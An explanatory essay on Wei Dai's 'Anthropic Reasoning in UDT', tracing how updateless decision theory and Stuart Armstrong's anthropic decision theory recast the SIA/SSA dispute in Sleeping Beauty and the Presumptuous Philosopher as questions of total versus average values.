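# Wei Dai's "Anthropic Reasoning in UDT" and the replacement of SIA and SSA by decisions

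## SIA, SSA and Dai's doubt about the probability of being somewhere

Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions about the world from the fact that one exists, and from where and when one exists. It faces a sampling problem, because a fact can become evidence only where somebody is present to observe it. Similarly, a net with a wide mesh catches only large fish, so its catch can't show that a pond has no small ones. In *Anthropic Bias*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) examined two rules for reasoning under this condition, the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA). They often give different answers, and sometimes very different ones.

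In September 2009 Wei Dai, a computer engineer, argued on the web forum LessWrong that an agent needs neither SIA nor SSA. His post, "Torture vs. Dust vs. the Presumptuous Philosopher: Anthropic Reasoning in UDT", applied his updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent chooses by considering the consequences of its choice in every world that contains its decision procedure. Such an agent need not assign a probability to being one observer rather than another, and the dispute between SSA and SIA becomes a dispute about what to value. Some months earlier, Dai had already doubted that a "probability of being somewhere" has a clear meaning.

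### Sleeping Beauty

Ordinary uncertainty is about what the world is like, while indexical (or self-locating) uncertainty is about where or when one is, or which of several copies one is. Adam Elga combined the two in one example in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000). Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her once, on Monday. On tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. All the wakings feel alike, and Beauty knows the arrangement in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin fell heads?

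A simple argument for 1/2 is that the coin is fair, Beauty was sure beforehand that she would wake, and waking rules out neither result. An equally simple argument supports 1/3, since over many repetitions a third of her wakings would follow heads. Elga defends 1/3 without appealing to repetition or bets. Beauty is in one of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin fell tails, she would have no reason to think Monday likelier than Tuesday, so she should give the two tails situations equal credence. If she learned instead that it was Monday, she should give heads 1/2, because the researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, and a fair coin still to be tossed has an even chance of landing heads. She should therefore give "heads and Monday" the same credence as "tails and Monday", which makes all three situations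 equal, at 1/3 each.

"Tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" are two places in the same possible world, so Beauty could know the complete history of the experiment and still not know which of them she occupies. Elga accepts the odd consequence that Beauty's credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3 overnight, although she has learned nothing that rules out any possible world.

### The two rules

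Both rules start from non-anthropic probabilities, which worlds have before anyone takes their own existence or location into account. In *Another presumptuous philosopher*, the statistician Olle Haggstrom (2022) describes an adherent of SSA as keeping these as a prior and then updating on being where they are, as a random sample from the relevant observers, called the reference class. Under SSA, one samples only from the members of this class who exist in the actual world, while SIA widens the pool to all possible observers, which in effect multiplies each world's prior by the number of observers there who are in one's situation.

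Let each of Beauty's wakings count as an observer, and let the reference class contain those wakings and nothing else. Under SSA the question is how likely a random member of the class is to have Beauty's present evidence. On heads the only waking has it, and on tails both have it, so the likelihood is 1 either way:

P(heads) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/2.

Under SIA the tails world counts double, because it contains two wakings like this one:

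P(heads) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2) = 1/3.

The SSA answer has a drawback when Beauty learns that it is Monday. A random waking is certain to be a Monday waking if the coin lands heads, but has only an even chance of being one if it lands tails, so SSA with this reference class raises her probability of heads to 2/3, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. Under SIA, her probability returns to 1/2, in agreement with Elga's second step.

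SSA can also give answers other than 1/2 on waking. Bostrom extends the rule from whole observers to "observer-moments", stretches of an observer's conscious time, and considers reference classes that include moments outside the two wakings, such as Beauty's hours before the experiment or the lives of other people. With *n* of these outside moments in each world, Beauty's evidence belongs to 1 moment in *n* + 1 on heads and to 2 in *n* + 2 on tails, so the probability of heads is (*n* + 2) / (3*n* + 4). This is 1/2 when *n* is zero and 2/5 when *n* is two, a case Bostrom works out, and it approaches 1/3 as *n* grows. He concludes that the puzzle has no single answer until someone specifies who else exists and who belongs in the reference class.

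### The Presumptuous Philosopher

The difference between 1/2 and 1/3 in a laboratory coin toss is modest, but Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA uses a case where the difference is much larger. In the year 2100, physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates. Both imply a finite universe, but T1 implies that it contains a trillion trillion observers, and T2 a trillion trillion trillion. The physical considerations favour neither theory, and the physicists are preparing a simple experiment that will refute one of them. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes T2 about a trillion times more likely than T1.

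The philosopher has applied SIA correctly. The priors are equal, and T2 has 10³⁶ observers to T1's 10²⁴, so the odds are 10¹² to 1 in favour of T2. SSA keeps the odds equal, provided that the same share of observers would have the physicists' evidence under either theory. A random observer is then equally likely to have that evidence under both theories, despite the difference in population size.

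Bostrom rejects SIA because it would let someone settle an open question in physics without doing any experiments. It would also make it certain that the universe is infinite, if that hypothesis had any nonzero prior probability. SSA depends on a reference class but doesn't specify which one to use. Suppose the class contains every observer who ever lives, and Adam and Eve know that having a child would lead to billions of descendants. They could then be almost certain that Eve will not conceive, because otherwise they would be the first two of billions of people, which SSA treats as very unlikely.

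### Dai's argument from independence

SIA and SSA both have unwelcome results. Dai responded by asking what the probabilities were for, rather than looking for a third rule. The question had occupied him for years. *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (Dai, 2012) puts Sleeping Beauty first and "indexical uncertainty in general" second. He addressed the question most directly in *Indexical Uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (Dai, 2009), posted earlier in the same year as the UDT post. It suggests that expected utility theory may not apply to uncertainty about location.

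Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, the value of an act is the sum of the values of its outcomes in each possible state of the world, each weighted by that state's probability. The axiom of independence is one of the theory's foundations. It says that for any outcomes A, B and C and any nonzero probability *p*, a person prefers A to B exactly when they prefer a gamble that yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise to one that yields B with probability *p* and C otherwise. For example, someone who prefers a train ticket to a bus ticket should also prefer a raffle for the train ticket to a raffle for the bus ticket, if both offer the same chance of winning and give losers the same book.

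The axiom is plausible when *p* is the probability of a world, because only one world is actual. Someone who gets the ticket does not get the book, so there is no reason for the book to affect how good the ticket is. The axiom also allows the calculation to go state by state, without considering what the same act brings about in the other states.

Locations within one world are different, since they all exist together. Even if a person assigns probability *p* to being the original and 1 − *p* to being the clone, what happens to each of them is real. Dai saw that these events could interact in two ways. They could interact physically, if an act in one place changes the effects of an act in the other, or through a person's preferences, if the value of an event in one place depends on what happens in the other. In either case, it makes no sense to value each location separately and take a weighted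 average.

Dai's example of interaction through preferences is a game with vaccines. Someone copies you while you sleep, and the original and the clone wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the clone. You want at least one of you to have a vaccine that works. Suppose, for illustration, that exactly one vaccine works and that each is equally likely to work. The original and the clone reason identically, so they press the same button.

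| Button | Original receives | Clone receives | Chance that at least one is protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | 1/2 |
| B | B | B | 1/2 |
| C | A | B | 1 |

C is clearly the right button, but it is hard to derive that answer from a calculation that uses the probability of being the original.

Receiving vaccine A is worth much more if the copy has received B than if the copy has also received A, so the local description "I receive vaccine A" has no fixed utility. If we assign fixed utilities to "I receive vaccine A" and "I receive vaccine B" anyway, pressing C has the value *p* × *u*(A) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(B). This average cannot exceed the larger of *u*(A) and *u*(B), so C cannot come out strictly better than both of the other buttons, whatever the values of *p* and *u*.

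Describing the consequences globally fixes this problem. "Both of us receive A" and "the original receives A and the clone receives B" have definite values, and the calculation favors C. But the global consequence of pressing a button is the same whether the original or the clone presses it. The calculation therefore multiplies the same value by *p* and by 1 − *p*, and the two products add up to that value, so the probability of being the original does not affect the result.

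In the comments on the post, Dai restated the conflict with the axiom formally. If preferences about one location didn't depend on what happens at the other, anyone who prefers A to B for the original when the clone gets B would also prefer A to B for the original when the clone gets A. In the vaccine game, you want the original to have A when the clone gets B, but B when the clone gets A.

### The reply from game theory

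A commenter, cousin_it, rewrote the example as a game for two strangers. Each sits in a room with buttons marked "1", "2" and "my room number", neither knows their own number, and both win $100 if they press for different numbers. Both should press the third button. The game is a coordination problem, not a paradox about probability. On this view, Dai had found that copies affect one another's results, which is a reason to use game theory but not to distrust the probabilities.

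The reply is a good one, and Dai once made it himself. In a mailing-list message, Dai (2002) considered two copies of a person who choose between options 1 and 2 without knowing which copy they are. If copy A picks 1, the person wins a good television, and otherwise a worse one. If copy B picks 1, the person wins a stereo, and otherwise the good television. The person prefers even the worse television to the stereo, but would rather own a television and a stereo than two televisions. Valuing each prize separately and averaging over "I am A" and "I am B" favours option 2, which leaves the person with two televisions. Dai had at first blamed SSA for this result, but he withdrew that criticism in the message. If a copy expects the other to choose 1, then choosing 1 as well gives the person the good television and the stereo. Choosing 2 gives an even chance of the worse television with a stereo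 or of two good televisions, both of which the person likes less.

By 2009 Dai had drawn a different lesson from the same kind of game. He granted that game theory dissolves the paradox, and pointed out that the solution to cousin_it's version doesn't use the probability of being in room 1. Another commenter objected that this was luck, and that the probabilities would not cancel in other games.

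A case from the same thread, involving physical interaction, supports the objection. A player enters a room twice and does not remember the first visit during the second. Button X pays $100 with probability *r* at each press. Button Y pays $150 with probability *r*, but only if it has not paid already. Pressing X both times pays 200*r* dollars on average, and pressing Y both times pays 150 × (2*r* − *r*²). Y is better when *r* is below 2/3, and X is better when it is above. At *r* = 0.9, for example, X pays $180 on average and Y pays $148.50. One can also calculate the figure for Y with a location probability, by assigning a 1/2 chance to this being the second visit and reducing the chance of a payout accordingly. But the size of the reduction depends on which button the player presses on the other visit, so the location probability is usable here only after one has fixed what the player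 does on both visits.

Years later, after a reader could not see how the vaccine game violated the independence axiom, Dai gave up part of the argument. He had been assuming causal decision theory, which counts only what an act causes. On that theory, pressing C looks like an even gamble between receiving A and receiving B, so preferring it to both violates independence. Evidential decision theory also counts what an act is evidence for, including what one's copy does. Pressing C is then a gamble between "I get A and the other gets B" and the reverse. This is not a mixture of the outcomes of the other two buttons, so preferring C does not violate the axiom. Dai concluded that the vaccine game is a stronger argument against causal decision theory than against independence, though he tentatively thought that the argument from physical interaction still worked.

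That leaves a narrower claim than the one Dai began with. We cannot generally evaluate a choice one location at a time and average the results, because the evaluation has to include what the other copies do. When the copies share a goal and the consequences are global, the location probability may then cancel, as it does in the vaccine game, but this does not show that such probabilities are meaningless. The vaccine game also takes place in a single world with a fixed number of copies, while SSA and SIA give different answers when comparing worlds where that number differs, as in Sleeping Beauty and the Presumptuous Philosopher.

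Dai concluded that the probability of being at a location would have to gain an instrumental meaning within some extended decision theory. One commenter suggested that in such a theory an agent might make a single choice among whole strategies. Indexical uncertainty would then appear only as the requirement that the agent act the same way in situations it cannot tell apart.

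## How the 2009 post turns the Presumptuous Philosopher into a choice

Dai published a theory close to that commenter's suggestion in August 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), and applied it to the Presumptuous Philosopher the following month.

### A decision as the output of a program

UDT treats an agent's decision procedure as a program, S. Its input, X, is a string of bits that holds all the agent's memories and sensory data, and its output, Y, is the decision. The agent decides what to do by considering what would follow if S, given X, returned Y rather than some other string, Z.

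If S returns Y on input X, it follows mathematically that any program that calls S with input X will receive Y. The agent can work out what difference Y makes by following the rest of that program's run. A choice can also affect a program that doesn't contain S, if that program uses another subroutine that always gives the same output as S, because whatever determines one output also determines the other.

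UDT represents each possible universe as a world program that contains the agent. An agent who doesn't know which universe is real has a list of these programs, P1, P2 and so on. E1, the execution history of P1, is everything that happens when P1 runs. The agent's utility function U assigns a value to each combination of histories ⟨E1, E2, …⟩. If the agent's preferences about one world do not depend on what happens in another, U splits into a probability for each world and a utility for what happens in it.

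That condition resembles the axiom of independence, but it applies only between worlds. Within a world, the agent values the history as a whole, as the vaccine game requires.

An agent can seldom be certain what its output would bring about, even in a program it knows well. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition" that assigns probabilities to the possible histories, given each output. He left open how this intuition works and how to translate a person's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. Given those probabilities and preferences, the agent returns the output with the highest expected utility.

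A UDT agent does not update on its input X. A Bayesian agent would eliminate the worlds incompatible with X, then rescale the probabilities of the others to sum to one. The UDT agent needs neither operation. If a world program never calls S with X, and nothing in it depends on what S would return for X, it adds the same amount to the expected utility of every output, so the agent can ignore that world when choosing. Rescaling would multiply everything that remains by the same positive number, which would not change the ranking of outputs either.

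Dai illustrated this with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, S receives the list of colours so far and returns a probability that the next ball is red, and a logarithmic score rewards accuracy. Suppose the first ball was red. The output of S for that input matters only in the orders of drawing that begin with red, which are half of all the orders, and in 4/9 of these the next ball is red as well. If S returns *q*, the contribution to the average score is

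1/2 × [4/9 × log *q* + 5/9 × log(1 − *q*)],

which is greatest when *q* is 4/9. A Bayesian who updated on the first ball would give the same answer. Updating would remove the factor of 1/2, but that factor has no effect on the best value of *q*.

The two methods can disagree if a world that never calls S with X still contains a prediction of what S would return. They can also disagree if some worlds call S with X more often than others, as happens in anthropic problems. A UDT agent considers the consequences of its output in every call, so a world with many copies of the agent can count for more in the decision without being more probable.

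### From single outputs to whole policies

In many descriptions of UDT, the agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation. In the 2009 version, the agent chose an output only for the input it had received. Dai had assumed that choosing the best output for each input separately would produce the best policy. He found a counterexample and published a correction in February 2010.

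The LessWrong reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* explains the fault with a simple game. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it either $10 or $20. A simulation determines what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and the agent gets nothing if the two choices differ. The agent should obviously take the $20 either way. But an agent that sees heads and chooses only for that case has to estimate what it would do on tails. Suppose it thinks it would take the $20 on tails with probability *r*, regardless of what it chooses now. Taking the $20 is then worth 20*r* dollars on average and taking the $10 is worth 10 × (1 − *r*), so it takes the $10 whenever *r* is below 1/3.

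In the corrected version, UDT1.1, the agent compares policies. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of a policy *f* as

EU(*f*) = Σ_E M(*f*, E) U(E).

E is a combination of execution histories, one for each world program, and the sum runs over all such combinations. M(*f*, E) is the probability, according to the mathematical intuition, that these histories would occur if the agent followed *f*, and U(E) is their value. The agent finds the best policy, *f*\*, without looking at its input, then returns *f*\*(X) when it receives X. In the coin game, the agent compares policies including "take $20 on heads and $20 on tails", which gives the highest sum.

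The September post came before the correction, but this makes little difference to the Presumptuous Philosopher if everyone who faces the decision has the same input. Real observers would have different memories, and the 2009 rule counts only the calls that use one's own X. A policy such as "skip the experiment, whatever else you remember" covers all of these observers.

### The price of skipping the experiment

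Dai added consequences to Bostrom's story, in which nothing depends on whether the physicists take the philosopher's advice. In Dai's version, the experiment costs one dollar. If the physicists skip it, people assume that T2 is true and build a power plant based on it. If T1 is true instead, the plant blows up and kills someone.

The T1 worlds and the T2 worlds each have a total prior probability of 1/2. The agent does not update on its own existence, so these probabilities don't change. But T2 worlds have a trillion times as many observers, and their world programs call S about a trillion times as often. Dai concluded that the decision's consequences are a trillion times greater in T2 worlds. SIA counts this factor in the probability of T2, whereas UDT counts it in the stakes.

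How much it matters depends on how the agent values a world. The post gives no threshold for skipping the experiment, but we can derive an illustrative one from its premises. Suppose each call of S decides whether to run one experiment, and a death is as bad as losing *D* dollars. Let *N* be the number of calls under T1, so there are 10¹² × *N* under T2.

On the total view, which values a world by the sum of its members' welfare, the expected costs are

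experiment: 1/2 × *N* + 1/2 × 10¹² × *N*

skipping: 1/2 × *N* × *D*.

Skipping the experiment costs less when *D* is below 10¹² + 1. The average view values a world by its members' mean welfare, so one divides the cost in each world by the number of people there. The experiment then costs 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and skipping it costs *D*/2, so skipping costs less only when *D* is below 2.

Someone who uses SIA or SSA and considers only the results of their own decision gets the same two thresholds. With SIA, the probability of T1 is 1/(10¹² + 1), so the expected cost of skipping the experiment is *D*/(10¹² + 1) dollars, compared with one dollar for doing it. With SSA, the probability of T1 stays at 1/2, so the expected cost of skipping is *D*/2 dollars.

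| Method | Probability of T1 | People whose costs count | Skip when *D* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDT, total view | 1/2 | everyone, added up | 10¹² + 1 |
| SIA | 1/(10¹² + 1) | oneself | 10¹² + 1 |
| UDT, average view | 1/2 | everyone, averaged | 2 |
| SSA | 1/2 | oneself | 2 |

If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, for example, the total utilitarian and the believer in SIA both skip the experiment, while the average utilitarian and the believer in SSA both pay for it. An observer who saw only these decisions could not tell whether the members of each pair differed in beliefs or values.

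The match with SIA holds only if the SIA believer leaves the other copies out of the calculation. Someone who raised the probability of T2 by a factor of a trillion and then added up the costs to everyone in it would count the population twice, and so get a threshold of 10²⁴ + 1.

### Torture, dust specks and Dai's three responses

The title of the post refers to a moral puzzle by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong. The puzzle is whether it is worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. If harms add up, enough specks are worse than the torture, a conclusion many people reject.

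Dai compared the dollar to a speck and the fatal explosion to torture. If everyone skips the experiment, he wrote, a trillion people save a dollar for every person who dies. On this reading, the philosopher's confidence in T2 amounts to being willing to let small savings for very many people outweigh the deaths of far fewer. Anyone who thinks no number of dollars can outweigh a death will run the experiment however many observers T2 contains.

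The comparison mixes the severity of a harm with the number of people who bear it. One commenter suggested replacing the torture with specks, so that each person chooses between one speck if they are in the large world and a hundred specks if they are in the small one. The total and average views still disagree, so the number of people is enough to separate them. On the total view, the single speck is far worse, because it falls on a trillion times as many people. On the average view, the hundred specks are worse, because their expected harm is fifty specks, compared with half a speck for the other option.

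Dai concluded more generally that UDT "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems", and saw three ways to respond. People with firm views about what to believe but weak moral intuitions can adjust their morality to fit. Those with firmer moral views can adjust their epistemology instead. Others can reject the whole approach because they think beliefs should not depend so closely on values.

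He had wavered between adjusting morality and adjusting epistemology. When he favored adjusting morality, he had argued for discounting the value of individuals by a measure based on complexity. In a simple version, a person counts for less the more information it takes to pick them out. It takes about 40 more bits to pick out one observer among 10³⁶ than among 10²⁴, so if each bit halves a person's weight, an observer under T2 counts for about a trillionth as much as one under T1. The extra weight of T2 then disappears, and the threshold for skipping the experiment falls back to about $2.

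At other times, Dai had argued that the choice of a prior may be more or less arbitrary, because he doubted that morality is objective. In UDT, the probabilities of worlds already help describe the agent's preferences, so an agent that cares more about what happens under T2 can express this as a higher prior for T2. Dai was not sure which of the two views was right, but he thought the approach was promising.

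### A bet between T1 and T2

Dai later restated the argument with a bet in place of the power plant. Everyone in the T1 and T2 worlds comes into existence as an adult who uses UDT, and is immediately offered a bet that pays $1 if T2 is true and costs $1 if T1 is true. After making some observations, they are offered the same bet again.

The agents have no reason to demand different odds the second time unless some observations are more likely under one theory than the other. An agent that learns only that it exists and has seen something has no such reason, because all the other agents would change their odds in the same way, and they might as well have used the new odds from the start.

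The initial odds depend on the bettors' values. If one bettor accepts, they all accept, and the bet transfers money from everyone in the T1 worlds to everyone in the T2 worlds. An average utilitarian who gives the two sets of worlds equal weight is indifferent, because the mean loss in one equals the mean gain in the other. A total utilitarian accepts, because there are many more winners than losers. With T2's population a trillion times larger, the total utilitarian would risk up to a trillion dollars under T1 to win one dollar under T2. A believer in SIA would accept the same odds when betting for themselves.

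Dai used this to explain why intuitions about SIA are unstable. Most people have some sympathy for both the total and the average view, and different thought experiments bring out one or the other. The explanation is plausible, but it assumes that people judging the philosopher's argument are already responding to the stakes for whole populations. Bostrom's original story mentions no stakes, and someone can find the philosopher's confidence absurd without thinking about welfare.

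The reader to whom Dai gave this explanation replied, "I feel cheated". He had hoped for a grand resolution, and the answer seemed arbitrary.

### Caring only about the actual world

A commenter on the 2009 post rejected its starting point. He said he cared only about the possible world he was in, whether T1 or T2 was true, so he might as well update on his existence. His intuition was to pay the dollar, which he took to mean that he implicitly rejected SIA.

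Dai answered with a problem that Vladimir Nesov had posed earlier that year in *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). Omega, an imaginary being that is perfectly honest and can predict people's decisions, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the money.

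After the coin lands tails, paying only loses you $100, but before the toss, being disposed to pay had an expected value of 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950. A UDT agent pays. S never receives the input "tails" in the heads world, but that world contains a prediction of what S would return for it, so the agent must include that world in its calculation. Dai argued that anyone who expects to face such situations would want their future self to care about worlds it is not in. He allowed that UDT might be too alien for people to adopt even if they wanted to, and thought it better suited to an AI.

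In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter proposed a version of the game without the gamble. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if you would also have paid after the other result. People who take the other world into account always gain $9,900, while people who ignore it gain nothing.

These games are a good reason not to make indifference to other possible worlds a general rule. They are less relevant to the Presumptuous Philosopher, where no Omega in one world rewards people for what they would do in another. The commenter's conclusion also did not follow from his premise, because someone who cares only about the actual world, but doesn't know whether it is T1 or T2, still has to weigh both possibilities. Adding up welfare with the probabilities kept at 1/2 gives that person the total view's threshold of 10¹² + 1. The commenter's willingness to pay the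 dollar must come from how he compares populations of different sizes.

### Nesov's complaint

Nesov agreed that UDT exposes mistaken assumptions in the usual decision theories, but objected that it answers none of the questions and "pushes the buck to unspecified 'preference'". The thresholds support his objection, since UDT is compatible with thresholds of both 2 and 10¹² + 1 and gives no reason to prefer either.

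Some of SIA's difficulties also remain when the problem is treated as one of ethics. Another commenter imagined an endless list of theories in which the first implies a trillion observers, the second a trillion trillion, and so on, while the prior probability halves at each step. SIA makes each theory half a trillion times as likely as the one before it, so the probabilities cannot add up to one. A total utilitarian who uses UDT keeps the sensible prior, but the stakes grow in the same way, so if everyone pays a dollar, the expected total cost is infinite. For an average utilitarian, the expected cost is one dollar.

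Dai replied to Nesov that we can still learn something from the exercise about both anthropic reasoning and preferences, because anyone with strong intuitions or arguments for or against SIA is now committed to what those intuitions or arguments imply about preferences. A third participant gave the example that a believer in SIA who maximises utility must accept a 50% probability of killing someone to save a dollar, which many people would find hard to accept.

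Another reader reasonably asked how that followed. The 50% is the prior probability of T1. By the SIA believer's own reckoning, the chance that skipping the experiment kills someone is about one in a trillion, and people take greater risks when they drive to a cheaper shop to save a dollar. Anyone who finds the same policy reckless at 50% but sensible at one in a trillion has a conflict between their moral and anthropic intuitions. UDT helps them notice the conflict but doesn't tell them which intuition to give up.

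## Armstrong's anthropic decision theory and Sleeping Beauty

Nesov complained that UDT leaves everything to an unspecified "preference". One response is to specify some preferences and work out what follows from each. Stuart Armstrong did this in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017). He had set out to find a new theory of anthropic reasoning, but concluded about three weeks later that UDT already contained one. He calls the result anthropic decision theory (ADT) and describes it as the anthropic version of the more general UDT. In a LessWrong announcement, *Publication of “Anthropic Decision Theory”*, he adds that ADT generally needs fewer and more natural assumptions than UDT.

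Armstrong doubts that the usual ways of interpreting probability work for Sleeping Beauty. If she goes through the experiment many times and always guesses tails, she is right in half of the experiments but at two thirds of her wakings, and the frequencies do not determine whether to count experiments or wakings. ADT therefore relies only on what "halfers", who answer 1/2, and "thirders", who answer 1/3, both accept: the non-anthropic probabilities, Beauty's utility function, and the fact that her copies decide alike.

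### Three principles

Armstrong's first principle is consistency over time. An agent can commit itself to a later decision if its later self will remember the commitment and have the same preferences. So Beauty can decide on Sunday what she will do at each waking. On Monday she can't commit to a decision for Tuesday, because the drug will make her forget it.

In some versions of the problem, nobody exists beforehand to make a commitment. In the "incubator" version, for example, a machine creates one person if the coin falls heads and two people, in identical rooms, if it falls tails. Armstrong covers these cases with a principle of irrelevant outside details, under which two problems with the same agents, choices, consequences and probabilities have the same solution, however they came about. To support it, he imagines a Beauty who has forgotten her life before Monday but still has her preferences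 and knows how the experiment works. She would have no reason to pay to get her other memories back before choosing.

Selfish agents need a further principle, called irrelevant inside details, because they do not share their copies' aims. Under this principle, agents should make the same decisions in two problems if both allow the same combinations of decisions and each agent gets the same utility from each combination. A causal decision theorist could object that this assumes copies' decisions are linked, although no copy causes another's choice. Armstrong replies that even causal decision theorists would want other people and their own future copies to follow the principle, so selfish agents could treat it as an agreement. This principle is the weakest of the three because wanting everyone to keep an agreement is not quite a reason to keep it oneself.

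### What Beauty should pay for a coupon

Suppose that at every waking a machine offers Beauty a coupon that pays £1 if the coin fell tails. Her utility is proportional to money, and the seller is a machine so that an altruistic Beauty need not worry about its profits. If she always buys at price *x*, she loses *x* on heads and gains 1 − *x* at each of two wakings on tails. On the total view, she adds these up:

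1/2 × 2(1 − *x*) + 1/2 × (−*x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2.

She should buy at any price below £2/3. The same is true of a Beauty who cares about nobody's welfare and gives all her money to a single cause, because the cause also receives two payments on tails. On the average view, Beauty treats the two wakings on tails as two people and takes their mean gain:

1/2 × (1 − *x*) + 1/2 × (−*x*) = 1/2 − *x*.

She should then buy only below £1/2. The two prices equal the probability of tails under SIA and under SSA.

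The average view gives £1/2 only if nobody else belongs in the average. Let Ω be the number of other people Beauty cares about, none of whom receives a coupon. The population is 2 + Ω on tails and 1 + Ω on heads, so she is indifferent when

2(1 − *x*)/(2 + Ω) = *x*/(1 + Ω), or *x* = 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω).

This price is 1/2 when Ω is zero and 3/5 when Ω is two, and it approaches 2/3 as Ω grows. In a large population, one extra person hardly changes the number Beauty divides by, so she acts almost as she would on the total view.

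SSA has the same difficulty with its reference class. Bostrom's calculation with *n* outside observer-moments in each world gives tails a probability of (2*n* + 2)/(3*n* + 4), which is the same formula with *n* in place of Ω. Armstrong therefore identifies the reference class with the people Beauty cares about. The boundary is just as arbitrary, but whom to care about is at least a familiar question in ethics.

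### Two kinds of selfishness

Selfishness is harder to define than altruism. Armstrong calls the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. If the coin lands tails, both exist. If it lands heads, only one does, and each is equally likely to be the one. A physically selfish Sleeping Beauty values only herself, so she places no value on a world that contains only Snow White. A psychologically selfish Sleeping Beauty also ignores Snow White on tails, but on heads she values whichever of them exists, because that person is psychologically identical to her.

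| World | Non-anthropic probability | Total view | Average view | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, Snow White exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2*x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| Buys below | | £2/3 | £1/2 | £2/3 | £1/2 |

The psychologically selfish agent has the same utilities as the average utilitarian in every world. The physically selfish agent's expected utility is 1/2 − 3*x*/4, half the total utilitarian's, so the two have the same threshold. Her price matches SIA because she ignores half of the heads cases, so tails gets twice the weight of heads.

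### Agents who are not identical

Up to this point, every Beauty knows that the others are exactly like her. To include agents who differ, Armstrong introduces "linkings", which are restrictions on the decisions that two agents could jointly reach, such as "we will decide alike". A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to decisions that make it true. For identical agents, "we will decide alike" is self-confirming, but "we will decide differently" is not, because they reason in the same way from that belief and so reach the same decision. An ADT agent accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same, then maximises expected utility given the linking and the non-anthropic probabilities.

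For example, suppose two agents serve the same cause, but each has an independent 50% chance of valuing a coupon at 5p more than its face value, perhaps because of its colour. They can safely believe that they will decide alike if the price is below £2/3 or more than 5p above it. Between £2/3 and 5p above it, the belief might lead one agent to buy and the other to refuse, so it is not self-confirming, and without it neither agent buys.

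More than one linking can be self-confirming. For example, if two causal decision theorists each expect the other to decide independently, both will do so, and their expectations will be correct. If different linkings favour different agents, the agents have to bargain, and Armstrong does not say how. He regards ADT as incomplete until someone adds an agreed way of dividing the gains.

### How the same probability can lead to different prices

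The price of £2/3 depends on both the probability of tails and how Beauty counts the effects of her choice, so a thirder can't use it alone to prove that the probability is 2/3. Suppose she values the winnings at both wakings. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she counts only the coupon in front of her. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), buying now is evidence that she also buys at the other waking, so on tails she counts two coupons.

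| Decision theory | Probability rule | Expected value of buying | Buys below |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | SIA | 2/3 × (1 − *x*) − 1/3 × *x* | £2/3 |
| EDT | SSA | 1/2 × 2(1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x* | £2/3 |
| CDT | SSA | 1/2 × (1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x* | £1/2 |
| EDT | SIA | 2/3 × 2(1 − *x*) − 1/3 × *x* | £4/5 |

A thirder who follows CDT and a halfer who follows EDT pay the same price, which is also the price Beauty would have chosen on Sunday. Armstrong points out that nobody could work out her probabilities or her decision theory from her purchases alone.

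The other two pairings can cost her money. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* considers a bet that wins $60 on heads and loses $40 at each waking on tails, which amounts to selling a $100 coupon for $60. A halfer who follows EDT expects to lose $10 and refuses. A halfer who follows CDT expects to gain $10 and accepts. A Sunday bet that wins $75 on tails and loses $65 on heads is also a good bet on a fair coin, but if she accepts every offer, she ends up $5 poorer whichever way the coin falls. Such a combination of bets is called a Dutch book. One is just as easy to construct against a thirder who follows EDT. She buys the £1 coupon at 75p, and a Sunday bet that wins 70p on heads and loses 60p on tails then guarantees a loss.

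*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) uses results of this kind to defend halfers who follow EDT. It also argues that CDT normally suits cases where the other relevant factors are already in the past, whereas a Beauty who wakes on Monday has yet to make Tuesday's decision. But a thirder who follows CDT also avoids the losses above, so those losses count against certain pairings of credence and decision theory, not against 1/3 itself. They also matter only to a Beauty who minds losing money at both wakings. Armstrong makes this objection to Dutch book arguments for SIA, which rely on the unstated assumption that the copies care about one another.

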